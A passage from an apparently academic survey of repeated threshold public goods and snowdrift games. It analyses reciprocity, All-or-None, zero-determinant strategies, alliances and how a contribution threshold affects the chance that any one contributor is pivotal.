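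The most tolerant reciprocators in the table, those with k = 3, do badly in both games. Without a threshold they would need about 43 rounds to persist, because three contributors barely get back what they contribute and free riders often join them. With a threshold of m = 4 they cannot persist at any number of rounds.

Strict reciprocators have more difficulty getting started in larger groups. Without a threshold and with r = 2, k = n and ten rounds on average, the tipping point rises from 51 per cent in groups of five to 76 per cent in groups of ten and 89 per cent in groups of twenty. In *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1988) analysed such reciprocators in a game without a production threshold and concluded that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become very restrictive as groups grow.

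Takezawa and Price (2010), in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, replaced the all-or-nothing response with a continuous one, in which players adjust their contributions in response to the others' average contribution. Takezawa considers Boyd and Richerson's conclusion premature because this one change alters the results significantly. It is doubtful how much of this carries over to a game with a threshold, where a group that falls one contribution short gets nothing. A gradual response suits a game in which a slightly smaller pot means a slightly smaller benefit.

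Tolerance can also evolve. Van Segbroeck, Pacheco and colleagues (2012) studied reciprocators in a repeated prisoner's dilemma played in groups, again without a production threshold, and interpreted a player's tolerance as their idea of a fair group outcome. They found tipping points, stable mixtures, and populations that cycled between contributing and free riding. The level of fairness that evolved depended on the game's payoffs.

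### All-or-None in simulations

Reciprocators are only a few of the possible rules based on the number of contributors in the previous round. Pinheiro and colleagues let all of these rules compete. Each rule specifies whether to contribute in the first round and after each possible number of contributors, which makes 128 rules for groups of five. In their main analysis, players in a population of 100 copied successful rules, games lasted 25 rounds on average, and players did the opposite of what they intended in 5 per cent of decisions.

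For groups of two to ten, the rules that prevailed resembled All-or-None. Players contributed after rounds in which everybody or nobody had contributed, and usually did not contribute after mixed rounds. This is not a reciprocator's rule, because a reciprocator who contributes after a round without contributors also contributes after every other round. When errors exceeded about 10 per cent, players also contributed after nearly unanimous rounds.

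All-or-None also resists a slower breakdown of cooperation. Reciprocators who rarely see a free rider behave just like unconditional contributors, who can therefore replace them by chance, and free riders can then exploit the unconditional contributors. All-or-None players exploit unconditional contributors themselves. When an All-or-None player makes an error, the round is mixed, so All-or-None players free ride in the next round while unconditional contributors keep contributing.

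Pinheiro and colleagues' game had no production threshold, and their main analysis set the multiplier at 85 per cent of the group size, or 4.25 for five players. The strategy recovers in the same way under any threshold, because recovery depends only on who contributed, but a threshold changes its chances of spreading, which depend on payoffs.

All-or-None players do poorly among unconditional free riders. A round in which nobody contributes counts as unanimous, so they contribute every second round and lose each time. In the running example with very long games and no threshold, they earn more than free riders only if they make up at least 88 per cent of the population. With m = 4 this share falls to 70 per cent. Four All-or-None players in a group with one free rider still produce the benefit every second round, and each of their contributions is necessary for it.

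### Longer punishments

A player who remembers more rounds can punish for longer. *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2017) proves that only generalisations of All-or-None have the following three properties. Players who all use the strategy keep contributing once they all do so, return to full contribution within a fixed number of rounds after any error, and punish a free rider for at least that number of rounds. Under these strategies, a player who remembers T rounds contributes only if, in each of those rounds, either everyone contributed or no one did, so a mixed round leads to T rounds without contributions.

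Hilbe and colleagues did not discount later rounds. Without discounting, and with a payoff of 0 in rounds without contributors, the strategy is an equilibrium if T is at least (u_D − u_C)/u_C. This ratio is 0.6 in the public goods example, so remembering one round is enough. With a multiplier of 1.2 the ratio would be 3.8, and the players would have to remember four rounds.

Their proof covers the games with a threshold, because they assume the same three conditions for a social dilemma that both running examples meet. But discounting brings back the second condition, that the punishment must be worth carrying out. For a punishment of T rounds the two conditions become

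δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ (u_D − u_C)/u_C and δᵀ ≥ u_L/u_C.

A longer punishment relaxes the first condition but tightens the second whenever a lone contributor gains. In the public goods example, the required δ falls from 0.6 with one round of punishment to 0.42 with two and 0.39 with three, approaching the 0.375 required by the trigger strategy. In the snowdrift example at m = 1, it rises from 0.56 to 0.75 and then 0.82 over the same lengths, because drivers must leave the road blocked for longer before anyone digs again. This obstacle disappears when m is at least 2. In the game with a fixed benefit and unshared costs, two rounds of punishment make All-or-None an equilibrium at δ ≥ 0.62 if m is between 2 and 4, but no length of punishment works at m = 1.

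Hilbe and colleagues tested the value of memory mainly in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. They checked all 65,536 deterministic strategies that depend on the last two rounds, with an error rate of 1 per cent. Eleven sustained mutual cooperation as strict equilibria, and all eleven behaved like All-or-None with one or two rounds of punishment, in three cases after a delay. In simulated populations of 100, when players remembered two rounds, cooperation rose sharply once b/c passed 1.5, but when they remembered only one, it reached high levels only above 2. Supplementary simulations of the public goods game with one round of memory also favoured All-or-None. None of these simulations included a production threshold.

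Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, also found that longer memory helps cooperation evolve, provided the game is likely to continue. They studied pairs of neighbours on networks, so their results concern the value of memory, not thresholds. On a network where cooperation in a single encounter needs a benefit ten times the cost, their formulas reduce the required ratio to 3.4 if players react to their partner's last move, and to 1.9 if they also take their own into account. These ratios assume deterministic rules and endless games without errors, and any error at all raises the first back to ten. Simple reciprocators may therefore be vulnerable to errors, although the simulations of groups suggest that All-or-None tolerates them much better.

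### Making up for a mistake

All-or-None gets players contributing again after a mistake but doesn't even out their payoffs. Suppose Alice forgets to contribute in the public goods example at m = 4. She gets 1.6 in that round and the others get 0.6 each. Everybody gets 0 in the next round, so Alice stays 1 ahead of each of them.

Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, constructed a strategy, CAPRI-n, under which Alice would make up for her mistake. It is named for its five rules: cooperate if everyone did, accept punishment for your own mistake, punish others who defected, recover cooperation when there is a chance, and otherwise defect. After Alice's mistake, the other players free ride for one round while she contributes, and then everybody contributes again.

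The aim is a "friendly rival", a strategy whose users cooperate fully with each other but never let another player earn more than they do in the long run. If a strategy has both properties and full contribution gives the group its largest total payoff, nobody can gain by departing from it. CAPRI-n players must remember the last 2n − 1 rounds to achieve this (nine for a group of five), but they mainly need to know what everybody did in the last round and who has free ridden more often.

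Murase and Baek studied a game without a threshold, but their argument also holds for the public goods game with one. All players receive the same share of the pot, even when that share is zero, so the difference between two players' payoffs depends only on how often each has contributed. The threshold does make repaying more expensive. In the example above, Alice contributes alone in the second round, and everybody has 0.6 after two rounds. Without a threshold, her coin would still have earned a return, and everybody would have had 1.

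The argument does not apply to the snowdrift game, because the cost of digging depends on how many others dig. At m = 4, a driver who misses one turn saves 0.25 but would then bear a cost of 1 for digging alone, so drivers who take equal numbers of turns can have unequal payoffs. The argument also fails when the benefit is fixed and costs are not shared, because full contribution does not then give the largest total payoff.

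In Murase and Baek's simulations with groups of two and three, CAPRI-n players were common at every population size and every benefit-to-cost ratio tested, and in groups of three they displaced nearly all others. They can also invade a population of All-or-None players whose memory is too short, by exploiting them repeatedly. Murase and Baek did not simulate evolution in groups of four, but they checked the strategy's two main properties at that size. Co-players with randomly drawn memory-one strategies never earned more than the CAPRI-n player, and four CAPRI-n players all contributed in 97.8 per cent of rounds at an error rate of one in 10,000. Nobody has shown that such a strategy would evolve in a group of five, with or without a threshold.

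### Players who belong to several groups

A player may belong to several groups at once, like a resident who supports more than one community project. *Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks* (Li, Wu and Su, 2025) models this with a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two players. Each link is a group that repeatedly plays a public goods game without a threshold, and players divide a fixed income among their groups.

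They prove that full contribution is possible if and only if trigger strategies are an equilibrium, so forgiving strategies cannot extend the range of δ that allows it. If all players have the same income, the same multiplier and the same number of groups, and divide their income equally among their groups, the smallest δ that allows full contribution is the same as for trigger strategies in a single group, which is 0.375 in the running example. The number of groups does not matter because a player who stops contributing keeps the income they would have put into all of them but also loses the benefits of all of them.

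When players differ, the whole population can sustain cooperation only if δ is high enough for the player who needs the most patience. Players with high incomes, low multipliers and few groups are the first to stop cooperating. In an example from Li and colleagues, four players form two groups of three, so two players belong to both groups. With equal incomes and r = 2, the players in one group need a δ of 0.5, while those in both need only 0.17. Moving a fifth of each single-group player's income to one of the players in both groups lowers the requirement for the whole population from 0.5 to 0.35, so equal incomes are not always best for cooperation.

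If players contribute a whole coin to each of their groups, a threshold of at most n − 1 in every group leaves the 0.375 unchanged, as it does in a single group. The result is different if players divide an income between their groups and the threshold is an amount of money. If five players each split one coin equally between two groups of the same size, each group receives 2.5 coins, which is below a minimum of four.

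## What one player can enforce alone

All-or-None and trigger strategies keep a group contributing only if the other members use them too. A single player acting alone can achieve the more modest goal of tying the others' average payoff to the player's own. Suppose Alice plays the public goods example at m = 4 with four people she knows nothing about. If the game is likely enough to continue, she can choose a strategy that makes the others' average payoff equal to 0.8 times her own plus 0.2. This relation holds whether the others always contribute, never contribute, contribute at random or coordinate against her. They can only affect how high the payoffs are, and whatever raises their average also raises her payoff.

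### Zero-determinant strategies

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies for the repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma that let one player fix the other's score, or force a relation between the two scores under which an opponent who adapts does best by giving in to extortion. Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could secure a player an unfair share of the rewards. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, belongs to the same family because it makes the two players' average payoffs equal in an endless game.

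Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014) proved in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* that these strategies exist in every repeated game that meets the three conditions for a social dilemma, however many people play. That includes both games with a threshold. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015) worked out the public goods game without a threshold in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, and their proof shows where the name "zero-determinant" comes from. A group of five has 32 possible outcomes in each round, since each player either contributes or doesn't. If everybody uses a memory-one strategy, a 32-by-32 matrix gives the probability of moving from any outcome to any other. Any weighted sum of the players' long-run payoffs is proportional to the determinant of a second matrix, built from the first. One column of the second matrix depends only on Alice's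 strategy, and another contains the weighted sum of payoffs in each outcome. If Alice makes her column proportional to the other, the determinant is zero, and so is the weighted sum of long-run payoffs.

A zero-determinant (ZD) strategy is therefore a memory-one strategy that forces a linear relation between payoffs. The relation usually takes the form

others' average payoff = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l.

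The slope, s, measures how strongly the others' average payoff changes with the player's own. The baseline, l, is the payoff at which the two are equal. Researchers distinguish four kinds of ZD strategy.

| Strategy | Slope s | Baseline l | Others' average in the public goods example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 | irrelevant | the player's own payoff |
| Generous | between 0 and 1 | payoff of full contribution | s × own payoff + (1 − s) |
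| Extortionate | between 0 and 1 | payoff when nobody contributes | s × own payoff |
| Equalizer | 0 | a value the player picks | l, whatever the player earns |

If a generous player with a slope of 0.8 earns 0.5 below the payoff of full contribution, the others earn only 0.4 below it on average. An extortionate player with the same slope leaves the others with 80 per cent of what that player earns.

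### How the strategy enforces the relation

After each round, Alice compares the others' average payoff with the level that the relation prescribes, given her own payoff. The difference is the gap:

G = others' average − [s × own payoff + (1 − s)l].

A positive gap means that the others did too well for the relation to hold, and a negative gap means that they did too badly. Alice's probability p of contributing in the next round follows from

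δp = (1 if she contributed, 0 if not) − φG − (1 − δ)p₀.

Here p₀ is her probability of contributing in the first round, and φ is a positive number that sets how strongly she reacts to the gap. She becomes less likely to contribute when the gap is positive and more likely when it is negative. This is Govaert and Cao's formula for games with a discount factor, written in terms of the gap.

To see why this is enough, let qₜ be the probability that Alice contributes in round t, with the opening round as round 0, and let Gₜ be the expected gap in that round. Averaging the rule over everything that might have happened gives

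φGₜ = qₜ − δqₜ₊₁ − (1 − δ)p₀.

If we multiply the equation for round t by δᵗ and add up all rounds, the term −δqₜ₊₁ in each round cancels the term qₜ₊₁ in the next, so of these terms only q₀, which equals p₀, remains. The last term adds up to −p₀, because the weights 1, δ, δ² and so on sum to 1/(1 − δ). The discounted gaps therefore sum to zero, and the relation holds for the average discounted payoffs. The proof assumes nothing about the other players, who may remember the whole game or act as a team.

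Without discounting, proofs used to assume that the long-run frequency of each outcome converges. An opponent can prevent this, for example by cooperating for 2 rounds, defecting for 6, cooperating for 18 and so on, with each run three times as long as the last. Ueda (2026) removed the assumption in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*. With δ = 1, the same cancellation leaves only the difference between Alice's probabilities of contributing at the beginning and at the end, so the sum of the expected gaps stays between −1/φ and 1/φ however long the game lasts. At φ = 1, the average expected gap over 100 rounds is at most 0.01 in either direction.

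### Why some slopes are out of reach

Alice's probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. If she contributed and the others still did too badly, the rule would require her to contribute with a probability above 1. If she free rode and they still did too well, it would require a probability below 0. She can therefore enforce a relation only if, whatever the others do, their average is never below the prescribed level when she contributes and never above it when she free rides. Govaert and Cao proved that a patient enough player can enforce any relation that meets this condition, provided that s is strictly between −1/(n − 1) and 1 and that the condition allows more than one value for the baseline.

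In the public goods example without a threshold, a generous Alice has the most difficulty when nobody else contributes. If she contributes, she gets −0.6 and the others each get 0.4. Under the relation, they should get 1 − 1.6s, which is at most 0.4 only if s is at least 0.375. An extortionate Alice has the most difficulty when she free rides on four contributors. She then gets 1.6 and they each get 0.6, which must be at most 1.6s, so s must again be at least 0.375. For other group sizes and multipliers, the lower limit on s for both strategies is 1 − n/(r(n − 1)).

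The opening round matters when players discount the future. A generous player must begin by contributing. If the others always contribute, they earn the baseline only if she always contributes too, and free riding in the first round would push the payoffs off the line permanently. An extortionate player must begin by free riding, because she could not recover a first-round contribution if the others never contributed.

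Fair strategies fail when the game may end. In an endless public goods game, with or without a threshold, a player can equalise payoffs with proportional tit-for-tat, contributing with a probability equal to the share of the others who contributed in the last round. If the game may end, a player using this strategy who opens by contributing among permanent free riders stays behind them, and one who opens by free riding among permanent contributors stays ahead. Govaert and Cao show that no ZD strategy with a slope of 1 exists for any δ below 1.

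### A group one short of the threshold

Frieswijk and colleagues applied these conditions to thresholds from m = 2 to m = n − 1. Their two theorems give the slopes that a sufficiently patient player can enforce.

| | Generous | Extortionate |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | s ≥ 1 − (n − m + 1)/(r(n − 1)) | s ≥ 1 − n/(r(n − 1)) and s > (m − 2)/(n − 1) |
| Snowdrift game | s ≥ 1 − cn(n − m + 1)/((n − 1)[(bn − c)(m − 1) + cn]) | s ≥ 1 − c/(b(n − 1)) |

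In both games, no equalizer exists once m is at least 2. For the two running examples, the lowest slopes are:

| m | Generous, public goods | Extortionate, public goods | Generous, snowdrift | Extortionate, snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | any above 0 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.64 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.84 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.75 | above 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.875 |

The limits on generosity come from groups that miss the threshold by one. At m = 4 in the public goods game, suppose two of the other players always contribute and two never do. The group fails whatever Alice does, so the others average −0.5 in every round, while Alice earns between 0, if she never contributes, and −1, if she always does. Under the generous relation, the others' average must equal 1 − s plus s times Alice's payoff. The lowest value this can take is 1 − 2s, when she loses one coin in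 every round, so it can reach −0.5 only if the slope s is at least 0.75.

The condition is easier to meet if fewer of the others contribute in vain, because their average is then higher. It is s ≥ 0.625 with one contributor among them and s ≥ 0.5 with none. At most m − 1 players, including the one enforcing the relation, can contribute in vain, so these are the limits at m = 3 and m = 2 respectively. In general, the others' average is −c(m − 2)/(n − 1) and the relation prescribes (1 − s)(r − 1)c − sc. Requiring the average to be at least the prescribed value gives the formula in the theorem.

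The same case sets the limit in the snowdrift game. When only three players dig at m = 4, they split the cost of 1 but the road stays blocked. Alice, one of the three, gets −0.33, and the others, two of whom dug, average −0.17. The baseline is now 1.8, so the relation prescribes an average of 1.8 − 2.13s for the others, which is no higher than −0.17 only if s is at least 0.92. Without a threshold, Alice can clear the road alone whenever nobody else digs, which gives the others 2, always at least as much as the relation prescribes.

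These numbers depend on how much diggers lose when their group fails. The limit at m = 4 falls to 0.82 if each loses the full cost and rises to 0.94 if each loses only c/m. With a full refund, no generous ZD strategy exists in either game. When the group keeps failing, Alice can satisfy the relation only by making herself worse off than the others, and she can't do that if everyone in a failed group gets 0.

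None of this depends on how much Alice remembers, since the two contributors and the two free riders ignore her. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, proved a more general result for two players. Any payoff relation that a player can enforce at all can be enforced with a strategy that uses only the opponent's last action and the player's own last probabilities. They also give a formula for the lowest discount factor. Nobody has yet proved a counterpart for larger groups.

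### Extortion that can backfire

The threshold has little effect on extortion because successful groups set the limit on it. In the snowdrift game, an extortionate Alice who sits in the car while the other four dig earns 2, and they earn 1.75 each. The relation sets their payoff at 2s, so s must be at least 0.875. Four diggers clear the road at any threshold m up to 4, so the condition doesn't depend on m in that range. Alice's advantage is small, because the others earn at least 87.5 per cent of what she does.

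In the public goods game, failed groups affect what Alice can enforce only if the multiplier r is below n/(n − m + 1). At m = 4 this bound is 2.5, and r in the running example is below it. If two of the other players contribute and two free ride, the others again average −0.5. The relation requires this average to be s times Alice's payoff, and she loses at most 1 per round, so s must be at least 0.5. If she free rides in the opening round, her average payoff stays slightly above −1, so s must be strictly above 0.5. At m = 3 the bound is 1.67, and r in the running example is above it, so the threshold makes no difference.

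Frieswijk and colleagues list extortion as a relation under which the player never does worse than the others on average. That holds in the public goods game without a threshold, where no group can earn less in total than one in which nobody contributes. Hilbe and colleagues state this condition explicitly. A threshold violates it, because a failed group loses all its contributions. If Alice enforces a slope of 0.6 at m = 4 against the same two contributors and two free riders, she averages −0.83 while they average −0.5, because her strategy makes her contribute in most rounds although the group never succeeds. She does better than the others only if their average is above 0.

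### Why nobody can fix the others' payoff

An equalizer would give the other players the same average payoff whatever they did. With a threshold of 2 or more, one player has too little influence to do this. If none of the others contributes, Alice's coin alone never reaches the threshold and they get 0, so 0 is the only payoff she could fix. But if all four contribute, they reach any threshold up to 4 without her, and each earns at least 0.6 in the public goods example and at least 1.75 in the snowdrift example.

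Without a threshold, a patient enough driver in the snowdrift game can fix the others' average payoff at any level between 1.75 and 1.8, mostly by clearing the road when they don't. Hilbe and colleagues found that one player can do this in the public goods game only if the group size n is at most 2r/(r − 1), where r is the multiplier. The limit is 4 when r = 2, so a group of five is too large, but at r = 1.5 one player in such a group could fix the others' average at any level between 0.2 and 0.3. Pan and colleagues also describe the possibilities narrowing as the group or the multiplier grows. Any threshold between 2 and n − 1 makes this control impossible even in the remaining cases.

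### When generous players are safe from each other

A generous strategy gives the other players a reason to contribute, because their average payoff is highest when Alice's is. Some of them may still not want to contribute, since a free rider may gain at the expense of the rest even as the average falls.

Suppose that all five players use the same generous strategy. They all contribute from the opening round onwards and earn 1 each in the public goods example. Now Bob switches to something else. Let x be his payoff and y the average payoff of the other four. Each of those four enforces the relation against a group consisting of Bob and three of the others. Averaged over the four, the relation is

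(x + 3y)/4 = sy + (1 − s), or x − 1 = (4s − 3)(y − 1).

No sequence of choices gives the five players more in total than full contribution does, so x + 4y is at most 5. If 4s − 3 is positive, Bob and the others are on the same side of 1, which can't be above it, so Bob gains nothing. If 4s − 3 is negative, they are on opposite sides. The others must then be below 1 and Bob above it, so every departure that reduces the group's total pays him. In a group of n, the generous strategy is an equilibrium exactly when

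s ≥ (n − 2)/(n − 1),

which is 0.75 for five players. At s = 0.8, Bob loses 0.2 for every 1 that each of the others loses. At s = 0.6 he would gain 0.6.

The condition is the same with a threshold, because full contribution still gives the highest total. What changes is the set of slopes that a player can enforce at all. The lowest generous slope in the public goods game, 1 − (n − m + 1)/(r(n − 1)), is at least 1 − 1/(n − 1) when

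m ≥ n + 1 − r.

With r = 2 and n = 5, this gives a threshold of m = 4. The lowest enforceable slope is then 0.75, so the threshold removes the slopes that Bob could exploit and leaves all the others. At m = 3, slopes between 0.625 and 0.75 can still be enforced, and Bob can exploit them. A threshold above n + 1 − r also removes some stable slopes. For example, with r = 3 and m = 4, the lowest enforceable slope is 0.83.

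In a larger group with the same multiplier, only a threshold close to the group size has this effect. With r = 2 and n = 20, the threshold would have to be 19.

In the snowdrift game, full contribution gives the group a total of 9, which no other choice exceeds, so the limit of 0.75 also applies. At m = 3 and m = 4, every generous slope that a driver can enforce is above 0.75. At m = 2, a driver can enforce slopes from 0.64 to 0.75, but they leave the driver open to exploitation.

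### A generous strategy written out

In the public goods example with m = 4, s = 0.8, δ = 0.8, φ = 1 and p₀ = 1, suppose Alice and two others contributed in the last round, one fewer than the minimum. She earned −1 and the others averaged −0.5. Under the relation, the others would average 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 = −0.6, so the gap is 0.1. The rule then gives 0.8p = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7, so she contributes in the next round with probability p = 0.875. Repeating this calculation for every outcome gives her whole strategy.

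| Others who contributed last round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4, Alice contributed | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.875 | 0.7875 | 1 |
| m = 4, Alice free rode | 0 | 0.3125 | 0.625 | 0.9375 | 0.85 |
| No threshold, Alice contributed | 0.15 | 0.3625 | 0.575 | 0.7875 | 1 |
| No threshold, Alice free rode | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.425 | 0.6375 | 0.85 |

Without a threshold, Alice is more likely to contribute the more people contributed in the previous round. With a threshold of m = 4, her probability of contributing drops when the number of previous contributors rises from three to four. After a round with three contributors, which fails, she contributes with probability 0.875 if she was one of them and 0.9375 if she wasn't. After a round with four, which succeeds, these probabilities are 0.7875 and 0.85.

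The dip reflects who gained in the last round. When Alice and three others reach the threshold, the fifth player collects 1.6 without contributing, which raises the others' average to 0.85, above the 0.68 that the relation prescribes. When the group falls one short, the free riders get nothing, so Alice has less reason to punish the others. If Alice free rode while three others lost their coins, she did much better than they did, and she compensates by contributing almost every time.

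The relation also holds against players who pay no attention to her:

| The other four, in every round | Share of rounds in which Alice contributes | Alice's average payoff | Others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 25% | −0.25 | 0 |
| One contributes | 56% | −0.56 | −0.25 |
| Two contribute | 88% | −0.88 | −0.5 |
| Three contribute | 85% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| All contribute | 100% | 1 | 1 |

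The shares are discounted the same way as the payoffs. In each row, the others' average is 0.8 times Alice's plus 0.2. She loses a lot by being generous when the group keeps falling just short of the minimum, because she keeps contributing to a project that fails every time.

The fourth row also shows that she controls only the average. The three unconditional contributors earn 0.36 each, while the free rider earns 1.36, more than anyone would earn under full contribution. The threat that keeps Bob contributing in the previous calculation comes from four players reacting together.

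### How long the game must last

Frieswijk and colleagues left open how patient a player has to be in a game with a threshold, but Govaert and Cao's method can be used to calculate this for any particular case. For the generous strategy with s = 0.8 at m = 4, the calculation uses three numbers. After a round in which Alice free rode, the others are below the prescribed level by between 0.2, if nobody contributed, and 0.95, if three others contributed without reaching the threshold. After a round in which she contributed, they are at most 0.6 above it.

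Her probabilities stay between 0 and 1 if

0.2φ ≥ 1 − δ, 0.95φ ≤ 1 and 0.6φ ≤ δ.

φ must be large enough for her to start contributing again after a round without contributors, but not so large that she overreacts to the worst rounds. The first two conditions are compatible only if δ is at least 1 − 0.2/0.95 = 0.789, while the first and third require δ to be at least only 0.75. At δ = 0.8, φ must be between 1 and 1.05, so the strategy above has almost no room for adjustment.

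Without a threshold, the others are never more than 0.88 below the prescribed level, and the required δ is 0.773. The threshold raises the expected game length that Alice needs from 4.4 to 4.75 rounds. At this slope, thresholds of m = 2 and m = 3 do not raise it. For slopes above about 0.84, m = 4 does not raise it either, because the others then fall furthest below the prescribed level when Alice free rides on four successful contributors.

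A group sustaining full contribution with generous ZD strategies needs the least patience at the lowest stable slope, 0.75. This slope requires a δ of 0.706 without a threshold and 0.75 at m = 4. All-or-None requires only 0.6, and the trigger strategy 0.375. ZD strategies require more patience because they must also enforce the payoff relation against players who behave absurdly.

In the snowdrift game, a threshold can make the relation slightly easier to enforce. For a generous slope of 0.95, the required δ falls from 0.914 without a threshold to 0.905 at m = 4. The hardest case for Alice is digging alone, which leaves the others further above the level the relation prescribes for them when there is no threshold than when there is one.

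### Large groups

One player's influence declines as the group grows. A generous strategy is stable only if its slope is at least 1 − 1/(n − 1), so in a group of 20 the others' average payoff must change almost one for one with Alice's. Slopes near 1 require long games. By Govaert and Cao's formula for the ordinary public goods game with r = 2, full contribution through generous strategies requires an expected 3.4 rounds in a group of 5, about 8 in a group of 10 and 18 in a group of 20.

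Extortion also weakens as the group grows. Pan and colleagues found that when the multiplier is not very small, the ratio of an extortioner's payoff to the others' average has an upper limit. With r = 2 and no threshold, this limit falls from 2.67 in a group of five towards 2 in very large groups.

Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, simulated a population of 100 players who played endlessly repeated public goods games without a threshold, with r = 2, and copied players who earned more. Players could be unconditional contributors, unconditional free riders, proportional tit-for-tat players, or generous or extortionate players with a slope of 0.8.

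In groups of four, cooperation emerged indirectly. Generous players could not invade a population of free riders, but extortioners and proportional tit-for-tat players could spread there by chance because they also earned 0. Once there were enough of them, generous players took over. Unconditional contributors then sometimes replaced the generous players by chance, and free riders returned to exploit them.

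In groups of eight, the population ended up with free riders or extortioners. Generous players were the most common type only in groups of fewer than six. This agrees with the equilibrium condition, under which a slope of 0.8 is stable against free riders only if the group size n is at most 6.

When Hilbe and colleagues allowed all memory-one strategies, with a multiplier of 2.4, average payoffs again fell as groups grew. All-or-None was more common than chance would predict at every group size they tried, but the share of time the population spent close to it fell from more than 20 per cent in groups of fewer than five to 12 per cent in groups of seven.

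They also fixed one player's strategy and let the rest of the group adapt to it. In small groups, the most successful fixed strategy was proportional tit-for-tat, which has the highest slope. Co-players cooperated more when they faced a reciprocal strategy, whether it was fair, generous or extortionate. In groups of eight, the fixed strategy hardly affected what the others did, except that they exploited an unconditional contributor.

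None of these simulations included a production threshold. The equilibrium condition still holds with a threshold, but the start is harder for a generous player. In an endless game against four free riders, a generous player with a slope of 0.8 loses 0.14 per round without a threshold and 0.25 per round with any threshold of 2 or more, because its coins then earn nothing.

### Alliances

Hilbe and colleagues suggest that large groups need something beyond repetition, such as rewards and punishments between pairs of members, institutions that enforce contributions, or alliances. Their earlier work on alliances considers k players who all use the same ZD strategy with slope s. Together they enforce a relation between their own average payoff and that of the outsiders, with the slope

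(s(n − 1) − (k − 1))/(n − k).

An alliance of several players has a lower slope than s, the slope of each member, so it can be more generous or more extortionate than any member could be alone. In the public goods game without a threshold, allies can extort without limit once they make up a share of (r − 1)/r of the group. For r = 2 this is half, or three players out of five. Three are also enough at m = 4, because individual slopes just above 0.5 bring the alliance's slope as close to 0 as they like.

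The threshold restricts generous alliances more. In the example, the lowest generous slope two allies can enforce rises from 0.17 without a threshold to 0.67 at m = 4. For three allies, it rises from 0 to 0.5. Four allies can still enforce a slope of 0 at m = 4, each with an individual slope of 0.75. The fifth player then averages a payoff of exactly 1 whether or not they contribute.

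## Setting the threshold: height, group size, refunds and uncertainty

Some minimums are natural, such as the number of lionesses needed to surround their prey, but in many human groups somebody chooses the number. Suppose an electrician offers to put up a streetlight on a lane of seven houses if at least m households each pay a fixed fee. Whoever organises the collection has to decide how high to set m, how many households to include, whether to return the fees if too few pay, and how precisely to announce the minimum.

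The variant with a fixed benefit and unshared costs suits these questions because paying the fee changes a household's benefit only when that household is pivotal. The light is worth 1 to each household, whether or not it pays, and the fee is c, which is between 0 and 1. On this scale, the running example has c = 0.5.

### The probability of being pivotal

If each of the other households pays with probability x, the chance that exactly m − 1 of them do is

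Pr(pivotal) = C(n − 1, m − 1) xᵐ⁻¹ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Contributing is worthwhile when this pivot probability exceeds c. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives (m − 1)/x = (n − m)/(1 − x), so the probability peaks at x = (m − 1)/(n − 1), where the average number of other contributors is m − 1. If the peak is below c, contributing dies out unless everyone contributes at the start.

The height of the peak depends on how much the number of other payers varies. This number varies most when each household is as likely to pay as not, so the chance of hitting any exact figure is then lowest. With a low threshold, the peak occurs where almost nobody pays, and with a high one, where almost everybody does. Either way, the number of payers is fairly predictable, so a household can be reasonably confident that its own fee will decide whether the group reaches the threshold. De Jaegher proved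 that the peak falls as the threshold m rises to the middle of its range and then rises symmetrically, so it is the same for m as for n − m + 1.

For the lane of seven houses and a fee of 0.35, the figures are:

| m | Highest pivot probability | Tipping point | Stable share of payers | Groups that get the light | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 16% | 71% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 10% | 26% | 57% | 0.48 |
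| 3 | 0.33 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.31 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 74% | 90% | 86% | 0.54 |
| 7 | 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 0.65 |

At thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 the peak is below 0.35, and contributing cannot persist. Lowering the threshold to 2 makes it possible, as one would expect, but so does raising it to 6. (The abstract of De Jaegher's paper has this backwards: it describes a rise from an intermediate to a high threshold as *decreasing* the probability of cooperation, while the results show an increase.)

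De Jaegher connects the result with Kropotkin's idea that harsh conditions encourage cooperation. Earlier models supported this idea by assuming that a pivotal player gains more in a harsher environment. In this model, the gain stays the same and only the chance of being pivotal changes. A pack might therefore cooperate when hunting larger prey but not medium-sized prey, even though a successful hunt is no more rewarding.

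Larger groups have more trouble with intermediate thresholds. The peak is 0.31 at m = 4 in a group of seven and 0.18 at m = 10 in a group of twenty. It approaches zero in very large groups, whereas at m = 2 and m = n − 1 it never falls below 1/e, or about 0.37. De Jaegher also calculated that if the cost and the threshold were both drawn at random, contributing would be impossible for about 17 per cent of combinations in groups of three, 28 per cent in groups of four and 46 per cent in groups of seven.

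In the running example, the cost is half the benefit, and the peaks in a group of five are 1, 0.42, 0.38, 0.42 and 1 for m = 1 to 5. Contributing can therefore persist among random strangers only at m = 1 and m = 5.

### How many contribute, and how easily they start

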